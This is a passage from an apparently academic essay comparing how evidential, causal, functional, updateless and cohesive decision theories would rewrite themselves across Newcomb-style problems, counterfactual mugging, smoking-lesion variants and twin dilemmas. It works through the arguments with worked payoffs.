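Before the first light, neither policy would be evidence about the coin. If an EDT agent could rewrite itself at that point, it would expect a 50% chance of torture under either policy, so it would install a policy of keeping the money.

### Payoffs that are no longer possible

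The evidential successor can also care about payoffs that an ordinary EDT agent would ignore. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out a game in which a fair coin lands and only the agent sees it. The agent calls Up or Down, and a demon who has predicted its strategy then guesses how the coin landed. The agent receives:

| Coin and call | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
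|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Up is clearly better after heads. After tails, an EDT agent compares two strategies that the demon might have foreseen. If it calls Down on tails, its call reveals how the coin landed, so the demon guesses tails and the agent gets 44. If it always calls Up, the demon has to guess at random and the agent gets 34 on average. The agent therefore calls Down on tails and averages 42 over many games. An agent that always calls Up averages 127, because the demon's random guesses earn it 400 in half of the games where the coin lands heads.

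Weatherson uses the game to show that EDT agents can foreseeably do worse than followers of one version of CDT. An EDT agent that could rewrite itself before seeing the coin would avoid the loss by making its successor always call Up. If the 400 were some other positive number x, always calling Up would average (108 + x)/4, which is better than 42 when x is above 60. So the successor's choice after tails depends on a prize that was available only after heads, which an ordinary EDT agent that has seen tails ignores.

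Weatherson also mentions a two-step game by Ian Wells in which an EDT agent pays in the first round to restrict its choice in the second. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, replies that comparing this agent with a CDT agent is unfair because the two start with different knowledge of what they will do later. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where EDT's defenders willingly compare winnings.

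### Facts known from the start

An EDT agent can do nothing about a prediction whose result it already knows. If the predictor acted before the EDT agent existed and the agent doesn't know what she did, the agent will commit itself to taking one box and can expect the million, whereas a CDT agent takes both. In a footnote, Meacham changes the case so that the agent knows from the start what the boxes contain. An EDT agent that can bind itself at any time will then take both boxes and end up with as little as the CDT agent, because it was never unsure about the contents.

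Meacham doesn't count this against EDT. In the transparent problem, the agent expects beforehand that committed one-boxers will be richer, yet it takes both boxes. An agent that starts out believing the opaque box is empty never expects committed one-boxers to be richer. It always expects to get nothing from taking the opaque box alone and $1,000 from taking both, and it is right if its beliefs are accurate.

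A critic could stipulate that the prediction had a 99.9% chance of being correct and argue that a committed one-boxer can therefore expect more. Meacham replies that if the agent doesn't know the chances, the critic is only exploiting its ignorance. If it does know them, its initial beliefs conflict with the chances it accepts, so its poor results are unsurprising.

This reply may show that EDT isn't irrational, but the endpoints still differ. If two EDT agents have the same preferences but only one learned the contents before it could rewrite itself, they will install different policies, and neither will have reason to adopt the other's.

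This happens only if the agent is almost certain of the contents. Suppose it gets a hint about them before it rewrites itself, and the hint is wrong with probability e regardless of what the agent will do. With a 99% accurate predictor, installing one-boxing instead of two-boxing raises the probability of the million by about 99e when e is small. The rise has to exceed 0.001 for one-boxing to be worth installing, so the agent installs it unless the hint's error rate is below about one in 100,000. A CDT agent in the same position would install two-boxing with or without the hint.

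### Whether a policy is evidence of the lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, an EDT agent is unsure whether it has the lesion both when it could rewrite itself and when somebody later offers it a cigarette, so no observation in between makes it abstain. Rewriting therefore helps only if installing a policy of smoking is weaker evidence of the lesion than smoking is. With the earlier payoffs and a lesion that always causes cancer, the agent will install the policy if doing so raises the probability of the lesion by less than 0.1 percentage points.

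Whether an evidential agent builds a successor that smokes depends on how the lesion works. If the lesion only produces a craving when there is a cigarette at hand, it has no influence on an agent that settles its policy days earlier. The agent's choice of policy is therefore no evidence of the lesion, and it chooses smoking, as a CDT agent would. If the lesion changes what the agent wants, and so which policies it favours, then choosing a policy of smoking is as much evidence of the lesion as smoking is, and the agent builds a successor that abstains. But an agent that can detect the change in its wants already has that evidence, so it may as well smoke.

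*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* shows that the answer also depends on how one extends EDT to a series of choices. Its example replaces the lesion with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent has a 50% chance of being infected at the start and would lose 10 if it were. It can pay a doctor 4 for a test and a cure. Later it may meet a kitten, which it would enjoy stroking.

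One version of EDT conditions only on the next act. An agent using it does not yet count how it would treat a kitten as evidence about its health, so it pays the doctor's fee of 4 to avoid an expected loss of 5. The other version conditions on the agent's whole future policy. This agent notes at the outset that it would not stroke a kitten, takes this as a sign of health, and skips the doctor. An EDT agent choosing a successor resembles the second agent whenever it regards the choice of a policy as a symptom.

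### Robots that do not know their own tastes

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski objects that the usual problem is inconsistent for a population of EDT agents, because they would all abstain and smoking could not be more common among those with the lesion. Demski fixes this by imagining robots whose tastes affect their calculations but not their beliefs, so that a robot can learn what it likes only from what it does. Half of the robots gain 10 from smoking and the other half lose 1. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and will destroy them all, so each of them loses 100 whether or not it smokes.

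CDT smoke-lovers smoke because smoking doesn't put them on the list, while EDT smoke-lovers hardly ever do. If robots smoked only through rare random lapses, smoking would be no evidence of being on the list, and the EDT smoke-lovers would start to smoke. If all the smoke-lovers smoked, smoking would be a sign of certain destruction, and they would stop. One reader of the post calculated that, with equal numbers of each type, the equilibrium is for smoke-lovers to smoke one and a half times as often as the others lapse. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being on the list instead of 50%, and the extra expected loss of 10 cancels the pleasure of smoking.

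Demski concludes that updateless reasoning doesn't help here, since there is no useful earlier point at which the robots knew less and could have chosen. Another reader suggested that they could rewrite themselves into CDT agents with access to their true tastes. If robots of both types did this, they would all become CDT agents despite their different motives. A robot would learn nothing about its type from the rewriting, and afterwards only the smoke-lovers would smoke.

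Someone in the same discussion pointed out that this outcome is not stable. A robot that dislikes smoking doesn't know that it does. It thinks there is a 50% chance that its CDT successor would smoke, which it counts as a loss of 1, so it expects to lose 0.5 by switching and keeps EDT. Switching then becomes a sign of being a smoke-lover, so the smoke-lovers no longer want to switch either. The robots that dislike smoking could write this dislike into their successors, but choosing to do so would be evidence about their tastes. The reader who had proposed the outcome accepted the objection.

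It is also unclear whether CDT is the better theory for such robots. In another version from the discussion, the robots are indifferent to being destroyed. A smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking if it is about to be destroyed but loses 90 otherwise, while other robots lose 100 by smoking in either case. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would ever smoke, so it smokes and gains 10. A CDT smoke-lover keeps its 50% estimate, calculates an expected loss of 40, and abstains. Some readers thought abstaining was right given what the robot knows.

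### Distant twins

The successors differ most visibly in the case of the twin near Neptune, whose move the agent on Earth cannot affect in time. A CDT agent installs a policy of defecting against the twin. An EDT agent knows that the twin has the same code and will go through the same rewriting, so it expects the twin to install whatever policy it installs itself. It therefore expects 2 from installing cooperation and 1 from installing defection, and installs cooperation.

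Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that the evidential successor tries to benefit the agents its parent was correlated with when the parent rewrote itself. Unlike an unmodified EDT agent, it does not cooperate on the basis of correlations that arose after the rewrite. It also wants evidence about whom its parent was correlated with, and changes whom it tries to benefit as it finds out. For example, if it learned that the engineers had loaded an unrelated program at the Neptune station, it would defect.

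An EDT agent's successor therefore also depends on when the agent rewrites itself. The table shows what each successor does, assuming that the predictor foresaw any rewriting that came after her prediction:

| Situation at the modification time | Causal successor | Evidential successor |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box, prediction still to come | one box | one box |
| Opaque box, prediction made, contents unseen | both boxes | one box |
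| Contents already seen | both boxes | both boxes |
| Transparent boxes, prediction still to come | one box if the million is there | one box if the million is there |
| Transparent boxes, prediction made, agent has not looked | both boxes | one box if the million is there |
| Twin with the same code, beyond causal reach | defect | cooperate |

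## What timeless, functional and updateless agents do with the power to rewrite themselves

CDT and EDT agents rewrite themselves because they foresee making choices that they now disagree with. The logical and updateless theories came from attempts to find a rule that agents would have no such reason to rewrite. In 2010 Yudkowsky argued that on a large class of problems a CDT or EDT agent would choose to imitate a timeless one, but it doesn't follow that a timeless agent would leave itself unchanged.

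### Counterfactual mugging

An agent using timeless decision theory (TDT), the earliest member of the LDT family, weighs its options given everything it has observed. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes a case where this causes problems. A predictor who never errs or lies tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on tails. The agent first hears of the game when she tells it that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

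Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. After the coin lands tails, paying just loses $100. Nesov adds that the predictor will never come back, and that the coin lands tails in practically every quantum branch, so there are practically no branches where another version of the agent gets the $10,000.

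Yudkowsky discussed the same problem in July 2009, with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. An agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to pay, but Yudkowsky had no general theory under which it would pay without rewriting itself. A TDT agent already knows how the coin landed by the time the predictor asks, and nothing it supposes about its own algorithm changes that.

TDT is therefore not a fixed point. A TDT agent that can rewrite itself before learning the result installs a policy of paying, though it would decline to pay if it learned the result first. Its successor still differs from a CDT agent's successor. Suppose the predictor scanned the agent on Sunday, foresaw that it would rewrite itself on Monday, and will use that scan to decide whether to award the $10,000. On Monday, a CDT agent treats the forecast as fixed, so it sees a policy of paying as an average loss of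 $50 and installs a policy of refusing. A TDT agent assumes that its algorithm gives the same output in the predictor's model of it as in its own hardware, so it installs a policy of paying.

Dai found another kind of failure while discussing *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. A predictor has built two TDT programs and asks you to submit a third. Two of the three will then play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. The TDT programs can read your program's code, but they aren't told which opponent they face.

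If you submit a CDT program, each of the two TDT programs is equally likely to play against yours or against the other TDT program. Cooperating earns a TDT program 2.5 on average and defecting earns it 1, so both cooperate, and your program gets 6 when it plays. A TDT program in its place would get 5. A TDT agent would therefore submit a CDT program, and if it had to play the game itself against programs that couldn't rewrite themselves, it would rewrite itself as a CDT agent.

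Yudkowsky replied that TDT is meant to be stable only where payoffs depend on what the agent decides, not on the algorithm behind the decision. He added that the TDT programs might agree to defect against anybody who submits a CDT program. Dai thought the submitter could deter this by being certain to submit a CDT program anyway. Working out who would back down required an account of which decision comes first logically, and TDT had none. Counterfactual mugging is a clearer failure for TDT, because its payoffs depend only on what the agent would do.

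### Parfit's hitchhiker

Unlike a CDT agent, a logical agent pays the driver in Parfit's desert without having to rewrite itself first. Even if it reaches town without having committed to paying, an agent using functional decision theory (FDT) pays because it reasons that if its algorithm outputs "pay", the driver saw this in its face and rescued it, which is worth $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $999,000, while if its algorithm outputs "keep the money", the driver left it to die, which is worth nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that FDT agents don't need binding precommitments, since they can adopt the best predisposition on the spot.

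To reason like this, the agent has to set aside its knowledge that it is already in town. *Operationalizing FDT*, a recent attempt to make the theory precise, isolates this step. In an ordinary causal diagram, everything downstream of an act lies in the future, so the agent has not observed any of it. In a diagram that includes logical facts, "I am in town" is downstream of "my algorithm pays", and the agent has observed it. Anyone defining FDT must therefore say whether the agent forgets such observations before it evaluates its options:

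| | Remember what is downstream | Forget what is downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the arrows into the decision | keeps the money | pays the driver |
| Leave the arrows in place | keeps the money (this is EDT) | pays the driver |

This also explains why the coin case is harder than the desert case. The agent's algorithm doesn't affect how a coin lands, so the agent doesn't forget the result. *Operationalizing FDT* handles ordinary coins with a separate rule that the agent never updates on observations. Even then, the agent refuses to pay if the "coin" is a mathematical fact that it has since worked out, such as whether some distant digit of pi is odd. Before doing the calculation, the agent would value a policy of paying at $4,950, so it too has a reason to rewrite itself.

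An agent that refuses to treat its present situation as settled can also look absurd. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a case where you have committed an indiscretion and a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer would save you from ruin. Under FDT you refuse, even though somebody is already blackmailing you, because people known to refuse attract less blackmail.

### Why updateless agents leave themselves alone

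Dai's remedy for counterfactual mugging was to stop updating altogether. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, set out two versions of his updateless decision theory (UDT), where p stands for the agent's prior, meaning its beliefs before any observation:

UDT 1.0: on seeing o, take the act a with the highest E_p[U | I respond to o with a]

UDT 1.1: follow the policy π with the highest E_p[U | my policy is π]

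Neither formula conditions on o having happened, so both kinds of agent pay the $100. They differ when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask an agent to press a red or a green button, wipe its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second round, and ask again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. A UDT 1.0 agent considers one response at a time. If it thinks that, whatever it does now, its other response is red with probability r, then pressing red is worth 5r dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − r), so it presses red whenever r is above two thirds. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies and presses green both times. A UDT 1.0 agent that foresaw the problem would have reason to rewrite itself to be more like UDT 1.1.

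The proof that UDT 1.1 is a fixed point compares any policy that includes rewriting with one that looks the same from outside but involves no rewriting. Under the second policy, the agent only pretends to change its code, then acts as the changed code would have. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. The two policies therefore have equal expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

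Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying". The agent settles everything in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot foresee. They prove a more realistic result for UDT 1.0, in which the agent knows only that its later acts will come from the same rule. For this proof, they assume that each rewrite changes a single response, that the agent expects no coordination failures like the one with the buttons, and that it can judge how good its best response will be before it knows what that response is. They compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you choose it.

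An older complaint is that updateless theories are stable almost by definition. An agent that always does what it would have wanted to commit itself to has no further commitments to make, whatever it would have wanted. Its stability is therefore no evidence that it started from sensible beliefs or evaluated its options sensibly.

### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham arrived at a similar rule while looking for one that spares agents who cannot bind themselves. Let S be a comprehensive strategy, ic the agent's initial credences and iu its initial utilities. The "cohesive expected utility" of S is

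CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

where ic(w : S) is again a placeholder. The two standard ways of filling it give

evidential version: CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w | S) × iu(w)

causal version: CoEU(S) = Σ ic_S(w) × iu(w)

Here ic(w | S) is the initial probability of w conditional on the agent's following S, and ic_S(w) is the initial probability that w would come about if the agent followed S. The agent performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to its present situation, and needs no willpower or earlier plan to do so. New evidence doesn't change how it ranks the strategies, but it still uses what it has learned, because a strategy assigns acts to decision problems and the agent's current beliefs are part of the problem.

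An agent may not know what its first beliefs were. For this case Meacham averages over the candidates, weighting each by the agent's present credence that it started there, and uses present utilities:

CoEU₂(S) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : S) × u(wⱼ)

Meacham holds that both rules recommend themselves in the cases where CDT and EDT do not. He cautions, however, that his test for self-recommendation covers only rules that depend on the agent's current beliefs, utilities and options, so it does not cover the first formula.

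People often object that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current beliefs, not its initial ones. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current beliefs, the objection assumes the point at issue. He concedes that the rules also have odd results. Under them, an alcoholic should go to the bar, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if he expects to start drinking once he arrives.

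### One fixed point for each starting point

The proof for UDT 1.1 works for any prior. It scores policies with conditional probabilities, but the same argument works with causal or logical counterfactuals as long as policies with the same outward behaviour still get the same score. So each combination of a prior and a kind of counterfactual should produce an agent that doesn't rewrite itself.

A small test bears this out. If an agent's prior probability of heads is h, a policy of paying in counterfactual mugging is worth $10,000h − $100(1 − h), which is positive when h is above 1/101, or about 1%. Take four updateless agents, two causal and two evidential, with priors of 50% and 0.5%. Suppose that the causal agents' policies can affect the mugger's forecast, and that each agent also plays against a twin beyond its causal reach, like the one near Neptune:

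| Counterfactual | Prior for heads | Against the distant twin | Asked for $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| causal | 50% | defect | pay |
| causal | 0.5% | defect | refuse |
| evidential | 50% | cooperate | pay |
| evidential | 0.5% | cooperate | refuse |

When the mugger asks for the money, all four know that the coin landed tails. Each would expect to lose by turning into any of the others, so none of them changes. Agents can also differ by being uncertain about their starting point. Under Meacham's second formula, an agent that thinks it equally likely to have started at 50% or at 0.5% values a policy of paying at about $2,450. Stability rules out plain CDT, EDT and TDT, but it gives no reason to prefer one row of the table to another.

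Demski's *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* (2015) uses the test more ambitiously, arguing that the right logical counterfactual is the one an agent would rewrite itself to have. Sandy, an agent that is updateless about observations, would like to bet on distant digits of pi. A predictor would give her favourable odds, but it cannot enforce payment, so it bets only with agents it expects to pay. If Sandy lost, she would prove what the digit is, rule out the case in which she won, and refuse to pay. The predictor therefore never offers her a bet, and she would gain by adopting counterfactuals that keep disproved cases in the calculation.

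Demski raises the objection that the predictor already uses some notion of counterfactual and may be forcing it on Sandy. He answers more generally that an agent that keeps revising its estimate of the updateless score will contradict its own plans, and so will want to freeze the estimate. That seems right, but different agents could freeze different estimates, and each would then be content with its own.

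### Which prior to keep

The agent's choices then depend on the beliefs it declines to update. Meacham offers three readings of these "initial credences". They could be the agent's actual first beliefs, though he finds it arbitrary to privilege the first over, say, the last. (For an AI system, these might be whatever beliefs training happened to produce.) They could also be the beliefs the agent ought to have if it had no evidence at all. Or they could be the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. On the second reading, objective Bayesians think there is one correct prior for all agents, while subjective Bayesians allow different agents to have different priors.

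Whether an agent should pay the mugger also depends on how likely its prior makes other kinds of predictor. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined an opposite predictor, who gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused the mugger. If an agent's prior gives probability q to meeting this predictor and 1 − q to the original game, paying is worth $4,950(1 − q) and refusing is worth $10,000q. The agent should pay only if q is below about 33%.

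A bad prior does less damage if the agent behaves as though it had updated whenever that is harmless. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, stakes of $10 and $100, and some practice tosses that the agent sees before the real one. If the predictor asks what the agent would have done after seeing those same practice tosses, the best policy is to estimate the bias and pay unless the losing side has a probability above 10/11. If the predictor instead rewards the agent according to how often it would pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the best policy is to pay regardless of what it saw. An updateless agent therefore takes account of evidence to the extent that the predictor does.

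They would like the same to hold for what an agent learns by thinking. An agent with limited computing power starts out with nearly arbitrary beliefs about mathematics, so it would be unwise to follow the commitments it would have made then. The 2015 proposal was to treat the results of logical checks as observations and choose a policy that responds to them. By 2025 Demski and colleagues were using full belief states instead of observations, but they had only a conjecture about which further conditions would make such an agent stable.

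### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

A prior can also leave something out entirely. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, illustrates this with a game of Chicken. A predictor moves first, swerving or driving straight, and Alice sees his move before she chooses. She loses 10 if they crash, 1 if she swerves, and nothing if the predictor swerves. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that she would drive straight whatever he does. A crazy one never swerves. If the predictor is crazy with probability c, a policy of always driving straight has an expected payoff of −10c and a policy of swerving has a payoff of −1, so she should drive straight if c is below 10%.

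Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors and plans to drive on. When the predictor drives straight at her, she realises that it might be crazy. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores this possibility and keeps to its plan. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have had and follows the policy that prior would have favoured. If Alice decides that she should have given each type of predictor a probability of one half, driving on is worth −5, so she swerves.

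A normal predictor can exploit this by driving straight in order to put the idea in her head. If she were closed-minded, he would swerve, but she would crash into every crazy predictor she met. Macé and colleagues show that in general no agent can be both optimal by its revised prior and safe from such manipulation, and they prefer optimality.

Open-minded agents may not be fixed points, because they might rewrite themselves to be closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think an agent would want to do this only if staying open-minded took more computation, if it expected to acquire beliefs or preferences that it now rejects, or if others treated the two kinds of agent differently. The last condition could easily hold, since a closed-minded policy may be easier to predict and so make a more effective threat.

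There is also no agreed way to revise the prior. One popular rule keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities, but critics point out that a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022) finds that arguments which all support the same response to new evidence support different responses to new ideas. De Canson thinks, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, that orthodox Bayesianism can handle the problem without being changed. Two open-minded agents that started with identical beliefs could therefore end up with different ones after having the same new idea.

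### What else would be true

Logical agents also still lack a general method for working out what else would be true if their algorithm gave a different output. The rule in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, that every implementation would give the same result, covers exact copies but not the rest of mathematics. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* considers what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. If we take this literally, we can subtract the same numbers from both sides and conclude that 0 does not equal 0. Alternatively, addition might behave differently for just these two numbers. FDT currently doesn't specify which facts change with the output.

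*Operationalizing FDT* proposes to recover the missing structure from patterns of dependence between logical facts, much as statisticians infer causes from data. An agent that already knows the facts sees no such patterns, so it would have to return to the beliefs it held before it knew them. Another suggestion is to count two facts as dependent if their shortest proofs share material, which doesn't require the agent to set aside what it knows. Neither suggestion is a complete method yet. For now, the procedure is to start with an intuitive guess at the diagram, which the agent then corrects.

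The recipe also doesn't specify whether to erase the arrows into the decision. Suppose you find a proof that either you will die soon or you will burn $10, but not both, although burning money doesn't affect your health. An agent that leaves the arrows in place burns the $10, and an agent that erases them keeps it.

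## The view that the successors largely converge

Philosophers designed most of the cases above so that the decision theories would recommend different choices. Nearly every one contains a prediction, a copy or a hidden cause that the agent's rewriting cannot affect, and the successors disagree about how to treat it. Someone who expects the successors to converge can accept this and argue that such cases will make up only a small share of the decisions an agent faces, or that sufficiently reflective agents would all treat them the same way, whatever theory they began with.

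### When the scores must agree

A policy's evidential and causal scores can differ only if installing the policy would be evidence about K, the description of everything the rewriting cannot affect. If the agents rewrite themselves on Monday and the predictor is not due until Wednesday, the rewriting can affect her prediction. The prediction is therefore not part of K, and both agents install one-boxing.

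An LDT agent gives the same scores if nothing upstream of the installation computes its algorithm, because supposing that the algorithm outputs "install π" then changes only the installation and its effects. An updateless agent with the same prior also agrees if the others have not yet observed anything that matters to their payoffs, such as the contents of the boxes or the result of the mugger's coin toss. If they have, CDT and EDT agents may still agree with each other, but the updateless agent may choose differently.

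Agents will rarely meet these conditions exactly, but small departures from them matter little. Let d be the most that installing any policy could change the agent's probability for any statement about K. Let R be the largest difference that K could make to the agent's utility under a given policy. The evidential and causal scores of a policy then differ by at most R × d, so a policy that leads on the causal score by more than 2 × R × d must also lead on the evidential score. Suppose the choice on Monday is weak evidence about an old inheritance of $1,000,000 and could shift its probability by one percentage point. A policy that leads by more than $20,000 on the causal score would then also lead on the evidential score. With the 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, a lead of $979,000, which is well above that threshold.

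The same reasoning applies to someone who builds a machine instead of rewriting themselves. If predictors will examine the finished machine, a designer who follows CDT and one who follows EDT will both build a one-boxer. Some AI safety writers infer that the philosophical dispute matters little for design, since on any of the main theories it would rarely be rational to build an AI that takes both boxes. That seems right if the predictors study the machine itself, but it is less clear if they studied the designer.

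### When the agent cannot tell which scan the predictor used

An agent may not know whether a prediction is upstream. Suppose a perfect predictor used an old snapshot of the agent with probability q, and otherwise will read its current code after the rewriting. Let m be the probability that she fills the box if she used the snapshot. A CDT agent treats m as fixed, and values the two policies as follows:

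One box: (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + q × m × $1,000,000

Both boxes: q × m × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The terms containing m cancel, so the CDT agent installs one-boxing if (1 − q) × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which holds for any q below 0.999. An EDT agent that expects the predictor to have foreseen its rewriting from the snapshot compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and installs one-boxing whatever q is. The two successors therefore behave alike unless the CDT agent is almost certain that the predictor used the snapshot.

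The successor might later get a clue about whether the predictor used an old snapshot or a fresh scan, such as a date stamp on the box that is not fully reliable. Suppose that a predictor who reads the current code also foresees what the stamp will show. The CDT agent will then tell its successor to take both boxes on seeing an old date only if that date would raise the probability of a snapshot above 0.999. If q starts at one half, an old date would have to be 999 times as likely with a snapshot as with a fresh scan. A rough clue would therefore not change what the successor does, but a trustworthy record would make the CDT and EDT agents' successors choose differently again. The CDT agent would pay up to q × $1,000 for access to such a record, while the EDT agent would pay nothing.

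The threshold is so high because the opaque box can hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. If the transparent box held $500,000, the CDT agent would install one-boxing only if q were below one half. The threshold is also one half in the dilemma against a copy, where installing cooperation gains 1 if the other player runs the agent's new code (probability 1 − q) and loses 1 if it runs an old snapshot (probability q).

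The successors can act alike in games with many players, even when most of the copies are upstream. In Oesterheld's game with 19 copies, each player makes a single move, either giving $2,000 to every other player or taking $5,000. Suppose that only k of the copies will inherit the agent's new code. Installing cooperation then causes k players to give the agent $2,000 each and costs it $5,000, so a CDT agent installs cooperation if k is at least 3. Its successor then also cooperates with the remaining copies, as an evidential successor would, but only because it cannot make a separate move for them.

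These calculations support convergence most strongly for an agent that rewrote itself long ago and deals with people who keep their information up to date. The support is weaker if the agent's old code is still in circulation, especially if the agent can find out who is using that code.

### An agent that may itself be the prediction

Even a small probability of being the predictor's simulation, rather than the real agent, can also lead a CDT agent to install one-boxing, provided that the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies how far this idea extends by asking when CDT, combined with suitable beliefs about where the agent is, permits the policy that looked best in advance.

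If the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. The argument may hold even without a literal simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether an agent identifies with something should perhaps depend only on how that thing behaves. An agent that expects a prediction to match its act exactly would then treat the prediction as a copy of itself, even if the predictor had only read its code.

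A less accurate predictor raises the question of how to count copies. Suppose she is right 75% of the time. One can model her as tossing a coin, filling the box at random if it lands heads, and simulating the agent if it lands tails. There are two agents after tails, one real and one simulated, but only one after heads. Some philosophers keep the probability of tails at one half and divide it equally between the two agents, so the agent has a one in four chance of being the simulation. Others hold that all three situations are equally likely, which is called thirding. One-boxing has a higher expected payoff than two-boxing, by $249,250 on the first view and about $332,667 on the second.

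For more complicated cases, Cooper and colleagues use a generalised form of thirding. They describe the other party with a dependence function, which gives the probabilities of its acts for each mixed strategy the agent might use. (A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each act and leaves the choice to a random draw.) They count a strategy as ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it has no causal reason to depart from it. What they can prove depends on the shape of the function:

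| Dependence function | Result |
|---|---|
| Polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients | An exact model with simulations exists, and every strategy that is best in advance is ratifiable |
| Differentiable | A model accurate for small changes of strategy exists, and every strategy that is best in advance is ratifiable |
| Continuous | Simulation models can come as close as one likes, and some of their ratifiable strategies approach the strategies that are best in advance |
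| Discontinuous | In some problems, no reasonable beliefs about where one is make the approach work |

For the differentiable case, they also give a rule that doesn't use simulations. It weights the agent's probability of being in another party's position partly by how strongly that party's behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's strategy.

These results show that CDT permits the best strategy, but it can permit worse ones too. In one example, Dorothea faces a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin Theodora, who makes her choice on two separate awakenings and forgets the first. If Theodora cooperates both times, Dorothea gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Otherwise she gets 0 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each awakening with probability

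F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea on each awakening and followed the majority with probability 5/6. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea would give herself a 1/7 chance of being real.

Her expected payoff, judged in advance, is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². Her best strategy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, which yields about 2.19 and is ratifiable. Always defecting yields about 2.08 and is also ratifiable, because one simulation that cooperates cannot change the majority if all the others defect. Cooperating about 36% of the time is ratifiable too, even though it yields about 1.68, the lowest payoff available. An agent that follows CDT in this way therefore needs a reason beyond ratifiability to settle on the best strategy.

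The approach has other limits. A predictor who fills the box only if the agent is certain to take one box would make the dependence function discontinuous. The results also require the other party to randomise independently each time, so they don't apply if Theodora tosses one coin and uses it for both awakenings. And the main theorems concern an agent that uses the same strategy whatever it sees, so they don't cover cases like the transparent boxes.

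The result also depends on what "best in advance" means. Cooper and colleagues use an evidential standard, judging each strategy by what one would expect on learning that the agent follows it. They point out that under a causal standard, the best strategy would depend on when it is judged. If the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, CDT recommends two-boxing when the strategy is judged at any time after the birth. A CDT agent that thinks it might itself be the prediction would avoid this result, and could install one-boxing even after an early scan. It would still reason differently from an LDT agent, because it believes that it controls either its physical act or the prediction, whereas the LDT agent reasons as if it controlled both.

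So the simulation argument can remove much of the difference between the successors, but only for CDT agents that accept these beliefs about where they are.

### Agents that know what they will do

EDT and CDT can disagree only if an act is evidence about something it doesn't cause. An agent that knows itself well enough may find that its acts tell it nothing new. Eells's tickle defence of EDT uses this idea. Demski defends a version for agents with mixed strategies in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (abramdemski, 2018).

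The argument assumes that the agent knows which mixed strategy it will use, and that every act has at least a small probability, so that the agent can condition on each act. It also assumes that only the mixed strategy influences the act. Demski calls this last assumption implementability and considers it the hardest to accept.

Suppose a predictor has examined the agent's strategy but cannot foresee the random draw. Given the strategy, the million is in the box with the same probability, m, whichever act the draw selects. Both theories then value taking one box at m × $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,000 more. The EDT agent therefore takes both boxes, except on the rare draws that select one box. It likewise defects against a copy whose draws are independent of its own.

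The same argument applies to the choice of a successor. If an EDT agent already knows how likely it is to install each policy, installing one gives it no further evidence about K, so its scores match those of a CDT agent. If it can rewrite itself on Thursday, after the prediction but before it has seen the boxes, it installs two-boxing, although an EDT agent without this self-knowledge would install one-boxing. The EDT and CDT successors then converge on the policy that CDT favours, but an LDT agent would still install one-boxing.

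An EDT agent could avoid this by scoring whole mixed strategies instead of single acts. Learning that its strategy was to take one box with near certainty would be good news about the contents. But an agent that already knows its strategy gives every other strategy a probability of zero, so it cannot condition on them. An introspective EDT agent will therefore rewrite itself differently depending on whether it compares its options before or after it knows what it will do, and EDT doesn't specify which comes first.

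Implementability can also fail if a deterministic agent and its twin run the same random number generator from the same starting value, because their draws will match. The agent's act is then evidence about the twin's act even if the agent knows its own strategy, so an EDT agent cooperates and a CDT agent defects.

### Expectations that experience can correct

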